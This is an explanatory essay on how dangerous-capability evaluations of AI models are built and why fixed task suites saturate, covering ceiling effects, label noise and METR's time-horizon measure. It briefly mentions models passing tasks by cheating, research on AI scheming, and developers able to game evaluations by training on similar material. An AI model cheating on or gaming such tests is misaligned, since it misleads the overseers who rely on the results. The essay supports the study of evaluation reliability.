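# When evaluation suites sized to past models cannot register the next jump in capability

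## How dangerous-capability tests are built and sized

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something that would make severe harm possible, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests, often before a new model's release. They usually use a task suite, a fixed set of tasks on which they score each model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, tabulated the tests that eight companies reported for their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had run suites on biology, hacking and AI research, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had reported almost no such tests.

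In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls an ability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The constraint depends on who is acting. For example, a sound laboratory protocol may help someone who has a laboratory a good deal, but it changes little for someone without one.

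Developers apply this idea through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, named in a company's safety policy, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Most such policies contain thresholds and compare test results with them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, puts a model at its "High" threshold for hacking if the model can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The framework is meant to prevent harm on a scale where thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or where economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

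### The argument from inability

Evaluators cannot test whether a model could bring down a power grid by letting it try, so they set safer, easier tasks and argue that a model that fails those could not do the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard form of this argument. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a model that cannot do them could not carry out any strategy on the list. The developer has to show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, that the training would have brought the ability out if it were there, and that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.

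A rule-out is a test result low enough to show that a model is below a capability threshold. Decisions to develop and deploy a model can depend on it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities needed to cause the harm. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already observed that early safety arguments would probably rely on models' inability to cause harm, and that models would eventually cross the thresholds if progress continued. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had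 not yet released.

A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may lack either the ability or the right tools, instructions or time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do and never upper bounds. Taken strictly, that would mean an evaluation could never rule out a capability. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) treat the claim that evaluators drew out the model's full ability as a separate one that needs its own evidence, and they recommend thresholds cautious enough to allow for some later improvement. On that view, failure can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on the tasks and the test conditions.

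### From a threat to a set of tasks

The template that Goemans and colleagues wrote for hacking shows where the tasks come from. The evaluator starts with a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. Their example is a technically minded person without security expertise who uses an AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Of the many possible combinations, the evaluator must cover at least those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because an AI model that cannot help with these attacks is unlikely to help with more sophisticated ones.

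Existing models influence the design at this step, although the template doesn't mention them here. The easiest threat is generally the one that today's models come closest to enabling. Testing for it first saves evaluators the work of writing tasks for harder threats as long as the model fails, because a model that fails the easy tasks would score zero on the harder ones. Once a model passes, the result doesn't show whether it could enable the harder threats, and the evaluator may have no tasks ready for those.

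Companies also place tests close to current ability to get advance warning. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2025 Anthropic used software tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint before its tests for automated AI research. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this arrangement assumes some lesser ability will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for evaluators to catch it.

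After choosing the threat, the evaluator writes tasks. The standard hacking task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the evaluator hides a string of characters in a target system and the model passes if it finds the string. Goemans and colleagues chose this form because it suits many skills and levels of difficulty, and because a program can grade it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three biology tasks, also graded by a program, that correspond to steps on one route to a hazardous DNA sequence. The model designs DNA fragments that fit together, disguises fragments from the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and writes code for a laboratory robot that assembles them.

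Automatic grading is cheap, fast and consistent across models, and an institute comparing a dozen models can hardly do without it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated tests especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money. But *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that deciding to automate creates pressure to test whatever a machine can readily score.

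That bias can make a model look more capable than it is, as well as less. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole. Safe substitutes for dangerous tasks add further uncertainty. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict real-world outcomes, particularly where people and AI work together. It suggests that researchers measure how similar a proxy is to its target, and show that results carry over between similar tasks before extending them to less similar ones.

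### Which tasks survive a trial on current models

Evaluators need to try out a draft task before using it, and they can do so only on existing models. The trial shows whether the instructions make sense, whether the grading works, and how hard the task is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check the range of difficulty, since tests that are too easy or too hard do not help to compare models. A task that every model passes or every model fails does not affect the differences between their scores. If today's models all pass 40 tasks in a suite of 100 and all fail another 40, every difference between their scores comes from the remaining 20, and the evaluator pays to run 80 tasks that do not affect the ranking.

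So there is good reason to remove both the easiest and the hardest tasks. But removing the hardest ones reduces headroom, the range of difficulty above what current models can do. A task that nobody has solved is also suspect because, until a person or a model succeeds, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether it is very hard or broken.

The search for rule-outs does push evaluators towards harder tasks, up to a point. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, as a weakness of their own template, that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks the model performs badly on. But a rule-out needs tasks that are easier than the harm, because a model can fail a harder task and still be dangerous. The useful tasks therefore lie between what models can do now and what the threshold describes. A suite confined to that range gives little or no information about how far past the threshold a model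 has gone.

Evaluators do extend their suites, usually after models have caught up. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and leading models could complete many of them by late 2025, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

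### Timing people on the same tasks

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same task. Evaluators therefore express a task's difficulty with a human baseline, which is the time or score of skilled people on that task. Baselines are slow to collect. For the software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers used recorded sessions in which professionals worked in the same environment as the AI agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The researchers kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts after removing failures, attempts with problems such as forbidden AI help, and attempts at tasks outside their selection.

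They then took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For attempts of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. For tasks that nobody had completed, they estimated the time by hand, so the figures for the hardest tasks are probably among the least reliable.

Liu and colleagues compared models with human experts by score, whereas METR used completion times. They recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, gave each at most five hours per task, and paid $200 for each task finished. The experts averaged 0.33 out of 1 on fragment design, 0.22 on evading the screening and 0.20 on programming the robot. All the models tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. The time limit probably explains part of this striking result. The experts spent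 175 hours on 34 scored submissions, or about five hours each, so many of them must have run into the limit. The baseline therefore measures what an expert can do in about five hours, and the same expert might score higher with a week.

Limited budgets lead evaluators to size tasks to current models. Each expert attempt at a month-long task costs a month of expert pay, and evaluators need several attempts to get a stable figure. If the best model can handle only tasks that take an expert an hour, it will fail the month-long task every time. It therefore makes sense to spend the money on tasks that take minutes or hours, since models pass some of these and fail others.

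### Tools, tokens and time

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, evaluators add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model continues from there. Evaluators also set an inference budget, which limits the tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), time, attempts or money that the model may use on a task.

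METR says its staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then launch six runs per task on a separate, larger set, each with a token limit and a time limit. Afterwards they check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. About a thousand runs should finish in a day, but restarts and repairs extend the process to at least a week or two.

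METR thus adjusts part of the set-up to each new model, so evaluators don't always reuse settings from the last generation. Its staff still have to judge how much is enough, and their experience comes from earlier models. A token limit higher than any previous model could use will be too low for a new model that can keep working productively past it. Cost also limits the size of tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to balance the number of tasks and trials against their budgets, and leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing are good practice.

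### Fixing the pass mark

Finally, the evaluator sets the score that determines whether the model counts as below the threshold. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the evaluator estimates how a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice" would each score with only internet search. The developer can claim to have ruled out the capability if the model does not raise the non-expert's score to the apprentice's. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which concerns models that might covertly pursue their own aims, proposes converting each task result into a probability that the model can do the task, then combining these into one probability that it has the dangerous ability.

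A threshold can also be just a number. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the example of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Showing this for a single task would take about 4,600 runs without a success, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 0.999^*n* chance of failing *n* times in a row, and that chance falls to 1% only at about 4,600 runs. With the ten runs per task that Liu and colleagues used, ten failures show with 99% confidence only that the success rate is below about 37%. With METR's six runs, the figure is about 54%. Pooling results across similar tasks helps, and few developers need a standard as strict as 0.1%. Still, a score of zero from a handful of runs on one task is much weaker evidence of inability than it may appear.

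Results from current models can even change the threshold for an alert. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company examines how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the level is still distant, it may update the threshold. This rule is defensible, because an alarm that goes off too early on every model soon stops being useful. As a result, though, "no alert" can mean different things for different generations of models.

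Barnett and Thiergart consider a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It should do about as well on further questions from the same set, but the problems real attackers work on don't come from that set. If the next model scores 95%, the evaluator knows that it has improved. But a suite built from tasks that earlier models could nearly do may not show how much the model has improved, or whether it can now do a different kind of task.

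## Why a test stops distinguishing models that pass nearly everything

Suppose that one model passes 95% of the tasks in a suite and its successor passes 99%. The successor may be slightly better or vastly better, and the two scores alone won't settle which. Psychologists call this loss of information near the maximum score a ceiling effect. Exam designers analyse it with item response theory, a family of formulas that predict a test-taker's chance of passing a task. The simplest of them uses only the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty:

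*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale here. An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by about 2.7, so the chance rises to 73% at one unit above the task's difficulty, 88% at two and 95% at three. The gains shrink because a probability can't exceed 100%.

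A task's information measures how much a pass or a fail on it narrows an estimate of the model's ability. It equals the square of the rate at which the chance of passing, *p*, changes with ability, divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. If *p* follows a standard logistic curve, the rate and the variance both equal *p*(1 − *p*), so the information does too. It peaks at 0.25, when the model passes half the time. At a 99% pass rate it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much, and it approaches zero as *p* approaches 1.

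### Three models on fifty tasks

Consider a suite of 50 tasks, all of difficulty 0, and three models with abilities of 3, 5 and 7.

| Ability | Chance of passing each task | Expected failures in 50 tasks | Chance of passing all 50 | Chance of passing 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.3 | 71% | 51% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 96% | 91% |

Moving from 3 to 5 on the scale lowers the expected number of failures by about two, while the equal step from 5 to 7 lowers it by only about 0.3. An evaluator who ran the models at 5 and 7 once each would see two perfect scores about two times in three. In the middle of the scale, a step of the same size, from −1 to 1, would raise the expected number of passes from 13 to 37.

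The hidden difference can still matter outside the test. If an attack took 100 steps, each as hard as these tasks, and a single mistake ended it, the weakest model would almost never complete it and the strongest usually would. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which would narrow the gap.

Adding more tasks of the same kind is a poor solution. Fifty tasks whose difficulty matched a model's ability would estimate that ability with a standard error of about 0.3 units. The same precision would take about 1,900 tasks of difficulty 0 for the model with ability 5, and about 13,700 for the model with ability 7. Scores near the top vary less from run to run than scores in the middle, which can make them look precise, but the differences between models' scores shrink faster than the variation does.

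Harder tasks separate the two models far better. On just ten tasks of difficulty 6, the model with ability 5 would pass 2.7 on average and the model with ability 7 would pass 7.3. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds this idea into an economic model of how tests lose value. In their model, a task separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and less well if it has leaked into training data. As systems improve, the tasks that best separate them are increasingly the hardest ones.

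Suppose a model passes all 50 tasks. A model with a true success rate of *q* would do this with probability *q*^50, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 94%. So the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 94%, which corresponds to an ability of at least 2.8. The result gives no upper bound, because a perfect score becomes more likely as ability increases.

To rule out a capability, the developer needs an upper bound on the model's ability, not a lower one. A suite can provide an upper bound only if the model fails some of the tasks. If the model failed all 50, the evaluator could be 95% confident that its ability was below −2.8, at least under the conditions of the test.

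Unlike the tasks in this example, those in real suites differ in difficulty, so the ceiling arrives gradually, as one group of tasks after another stops producing failures. Some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, and longer formulas account for this by giving each task its own slope. METR fits a similar curve with task length in place of difficulty, and all these curves flatten at the top.

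### Measuring saturation

A test is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and evaluators can no longer tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) created an index of saturation and applied it to 60 benchmarks, standard tests developers use to compare language models.

Akhtar and colleagues call a test stagnated if the top models' scores bunch together well below the ceiling. The cause might be a weakness that current models share, noisy scoring or a flaw in the test, and a new type of model may spread the scores out again. Human-level performance doesn't count as saturation under their definition, because models can all beat people and still differ from one another. The biology tasks of Liu and colleagues therefore don't count as saturated just because every model beat the median expert.

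The index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is roughly how large a gap chance alone would produce. The index equals 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 when the gap is large compared with the standard error. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error at 3.4 percentage points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

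By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those reached 0.9. But the count includes tests on which scores have stagnated, because the researchers had no independent estimate of each test's ceiling and used the best score so far instead. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%.

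The index also depends heavily on an adjustment for test size. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to keep the largest from dominating. The 500 problems of Math-500 therefore count as about 22. If all 500 counted, the index would drop from 0.92 to 0.14, although the gap between the first and fifth models would still not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Without the adjustment, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation category, but the overall ranking of benchmarks remains much the same. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

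A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Private test questions made no reliable difference, and neither did open-ended answers or questions that avoid a fixed template. The result on privacy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

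Most of these benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning or coding. Dangerous-capability suites are often smaller (METR's had 228 tasks after its enlargement), so they have less power to separate close scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that saturation also depends on which models an evaluator compares and how they run the test. It cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the rest would have had trouble judging whether a lead of a point or two reflected a real difference.

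### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

The highest score a model can realistically get on a test is often below 100% because the answer key is wrong for some questions. Researchers call such errors label noise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, contain errors. A model that knew every answer would therefore score about 93%.

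Lee gives MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Gains slowed sharply after GPT-4, but the shortfall from a ceiling of 93.5% still fell from 7.1 points for GPT-4 to 3.3 for GPT-4.1. If both models lost the marks on all the faulty questions, GPT-4.1 made fewer than half as many real mistakes as GPT-4.

Programming tasks have the same problem when the grading program is too strict. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

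Label noise is a serious problem for rule-outs because it can produce a false upper bound on a model's ability. Suppose three of the 50 tasks in the earlier example have faulty graders that fail every correct solution. A model with ability 7 would most likely pass the other 47 and score 94%. An evaluator who trusted the graders would estimate its ability at about 2.75 and be 95% confident that it was below about 4.1, which is far below its true ability. The evaluator can guard against this error by reading the failed attempts, and near the ceiling there are usually few enough to read them all.

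A score above the noise ceiling is a warning because the model must have matched some wrong answers in the key. This can happen by luck or because the model made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, but if it happens often, the model has probably seen the key.

### How quickly headroom disappears

Test makers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test. Because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compiled *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects. They intended it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". They tried each question on leading models first and rejected it if the models answered correctly.

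This filter left the exam with a lot of headroom because it removed questions that existing models could already answer. It also lets through questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues followed it with two stages of human review and, after release, a period for public corrections, which should have caught some of these errors.

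Phan and colleagues reported that the best model scored 8% on the full exam in early 2025. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%, according to Lee. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Part of that rise comes from changes in the test conditions. An online summary of the exam, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids. If tools help other models about as much, they account for only a small part of the increase from 8%. Refusals marked as wrong lower the highest possible score, just as faulty questions do. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in a test by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis despite refusing 9% of the questions,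 according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

The exam still separated leading models when Akhtar and colleagues examined it. Its top five were spread over 11 points, and its index was low, at 0.22. But there may be little room left. If all the questions were equally hard, the item-response formula would make the rise from 8% to 74.2% a step of 3.5 units of ability. Another step of that size would take a model to 99%, leaving one percentage point for all later gains. This is only a rough guide because the real questions differ in difficulty, and errors in the answer key would lower the ceiling.

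### Whether a jump has a size

The calculations above treat a step from ability 3 to 5 as equal to a step from 5 to 7, in the sense that each multiplies the odds of passing any task by about 7.4. The two steps may still not be equal improvements in hacking or in AI research. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat.

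Lewis separates two links, one from the score to what the test measures, and another from what the test measures to what people care about. Scores can rank test-takers correctly even when these links are loose. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four. But it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better at maths, and it is just as unjustified to infer the size of an improvement in AI from a benchmark score.

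Other measures have the same problem. Elo ratings, which chess players use, have a consistent unit based on the odds of winning. But the best chess programs never lose to people, which implies an infinite rating gap, and few would call them infinitely better at chess. Researchers can measure how accurately a model predicts text, but halving the error doesn't necessarily make the model twice as capable. In combined capability indices, the size of the intervals depends on the curve that researchers choose to fit.

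The item-response formula has equal units because it assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply. Lewis grants that evaluators might find a set of tasks that satisfies this assumption, but the resulting scale would measure success at those tasks, and equal steps on it might not be equal steps in the underlying skill. If evaluators instead drop the assumption that every task follows the same curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

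Lewis's most vivid example uses METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If each extra minute represented the same amount of capability, the step between these two versions would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this comparison may be unfair, since the estimates are very uncertain at that length. Measured in doublings, the same step looks modest, at about 1.3 compared with about 13 from GPT-2, whose horizon Lee puts at two seconds, to Opus 4.5. METR's data can't show which scale is right for capability.

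New tasks can also create an apparent jump. Suppose a model improves from half a unit below a task's difficulty to half a unit above it. Under the item-response formula, its chance of passing rises from 38% to 62% on an ordinary task, but from 27% to 73% on a task with twice the slope. An evaluator who switches from ordinary tasks to steeper ones will see faster progress even if models improve at a constant rate. Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration of AI in 2024, when many new reasoning tests appeared, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

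The ceiling effect still holds, because models that pass 99.3% and 99.9% of tasks are hard to tell apart in 50 attempts, whatever units we use for the difference. Developers don't need equal units to apply a capability threshold either, since they only have to know whether a model is above it. But a claim that one release was a bigger jump than another does depend on the scale, so anyone who makes it has to name the scale and defend it.

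It is safer to define a jump by what a new model can do that the previous one could not, such as completing an attack on a type of network where every earlier model had failed. Lewis similarly recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for example, one can look at incidents, insurance premiums, recorded vulnerabilities and results on hacking tests. Hacking tests can help with that judgement only while models still fail some of the tasks, because two perfect scores don't show which model is better.

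## Task length: the time-horizon measure and the limit of its longest tasks

Task length is an attractive measure of difficulty because it has no maximum. A task can take an expert a minute, a week or a year. METR's 50% time horizon uses task length to put models on one scale, from seconds for GPT-2 to many hours for the leading models of 2026. But the scale reaches only as far as the longest tasks METR has prepared, and by May 2026 the best models had come too close to that limit for METR to measure them reliably.

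### From human times to a horizon

METR first gives each task a length, using timed human attempts where it has them and an expert's estimate where it doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite have estimated lengths. The people METR times have no background knowledge of the task, so METR describes a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

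The model then attempts every task several times. METR's current procedure uses six runs per task, while *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, METR, 2026) gives eight as typical. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the model takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

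Next, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human time. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses *h* and *β* separately for each model, using the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The equation is the item-response formula with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

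Some tasks are variants of one another, and METR groups these into about 80 families. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Measuring horizons for much higher success rates is not feasible. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the suite. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

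Finally, METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the result depends on the tasks it happened to choose. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way. It fits the curve to this new set and records the horizon. It repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons as its confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for error in the human times.

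Repeated runs of the same task add less evidence than runs of separate tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model ran a task repeatedly, every run had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Six runs on each of 31 long tasks therefore provide much less evidence than 186 separate tasks would.

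### A horizon beyond the longest task

Even when a model passes well over half of the longest tasks in a suite, the formula can produce a 50% horizon by extrapolating beyond them. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours, and a model passes 80% of them and 95% of one-hour tasks. The natural logarithm of its odds of passing falls from 2.94 at one hour to 1.39 at eight hours. This is a drop of 1.56 over three doublings of task length, or 0.52 per doubling. At this rate, the log odds reach zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance of passing, after another 2.67 doublings. The estimated horizon is therefore 8 × 2^2.67, or about 51 hours.

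Small changes in the results move this figure a long way:

| Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 28 hours |
| 95% | 80% | 51 hours |
| 95% | 85% | 158 hours |
| 98% | 80% | 25 hours |

With 31 eight-hour tasks, a change of five percentage points in the success rate is one or two tasks. Even if each task gave a clear result, chance alone would produce a standard error of about seven points. An evaluator could therefore easily get a time horizon of 28 hours or 158 hours for the same model.

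The model in the last row does better on short tasks and equally well on long ones, yet its horizon is only half as long. This is because its success rate falls more steeply between one hour and eight, and the formula extends that steeper fall beyond the data.

Barry produced the same effect with real results. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, so Barry altered the data to make it pass all of them. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubled to more than two hours.

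### How the suite ran out

According to Kwa, METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in one or two years. This makes the suite informative for the next few generations of models, but also roughly limits how long it stays useful.

The shortage of tasks was apparent before models reached the longest ones. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 pointed out that that year's leading models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to. In a reply to the post, one reader agreed that single measurements were noisy and easy to game, but argued that six years of earlier data and similar trends on other tests still supported the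 finding of exponential growth.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, the grading had errors, or models could easily pass by cheating. The additions made measurements near the top more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the confidence interval narrowed from about 2–21 hours to about 3–12 hours.

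In METR's new suite, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these that METR had timed on people fell from six to five. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. When it released the suite, METR acknowledged that the latest models already succeeded on all but relatively few of the tasks.

Opus 4.6 followed in February. Lee reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with an upper bound near 60 hours, five times the estimate. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR's post-2023 data suggest, a fivefold difference amounts to about ten months of progress. The same results could therefore fit both a model exactly on trend and one about ten months ahead of it.

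The fitted curve shows why the upper bound is so high. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task, and the suite contains no longer tasks. An evaluator would have to extend the curve to nearly 500 hours to find the task length at which the model would succeed 10% of the time. To rule out the ability to carry out projects lasting months, a developer would need evidence that the model consistently fails long tasks, but the fitted curve doesn't predict near-certain failure at any task length in the suite.

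On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The limit is well below the 30 hours of the longest tasks because finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The longest tasks are less than twice as long as a 16-hour task. If success fell off as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still pass about 41% of 30-hour tasks. Telling 41% from 50% takes hundreds of tasks, and the suite has only 31 of eight hours or more.

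Models reached the limit sooner than the long-run trend implied. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that growth at the average rate since 2019 would have put the longest horizon at somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR has since turned to longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

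### New tasks changed the trend

Version 1.1 also provides a test of how much the measured rate of progress depends on the choice of tasks. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite, the leading horizon's doubling time, counting only models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons therefore grew 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold a year on the new one.

Older models did worse on the new suite and newer ones did better, which made the trend steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR had also switched the software that runs its tests, but it attributes only a small share of the changes to the switch. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

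The doubling times from the two suites are consistent, since the new figure falls just inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval indicates how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in version 1.1 came from the old suite. That replacing only some of the tasks changed the estimate this much suggests that the doubling time depends quite strongly on task selection. The two estimates also use slightly different sets of models, which may account for some of the difference.

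The choice of period affects the doubling time even more. From 2019 onwards, it is 196 days with either suite, partly because METR reused the old measurements for models from before 2023. From 2024 onwards, it is 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new.

### One model, several horizons

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. It had used regularisation, a penalty that pulls a fitted curve towards a simpler shape, and the penalty made the curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve gives a longer horizon for a strong model, whose curve crosses 50% near the suite's longest tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

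Barry then examined what other defensible changes to the analysis would do. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive, as the model closest to the end of the suite:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, corrected | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 hours |
| One slope (*β*) shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
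| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

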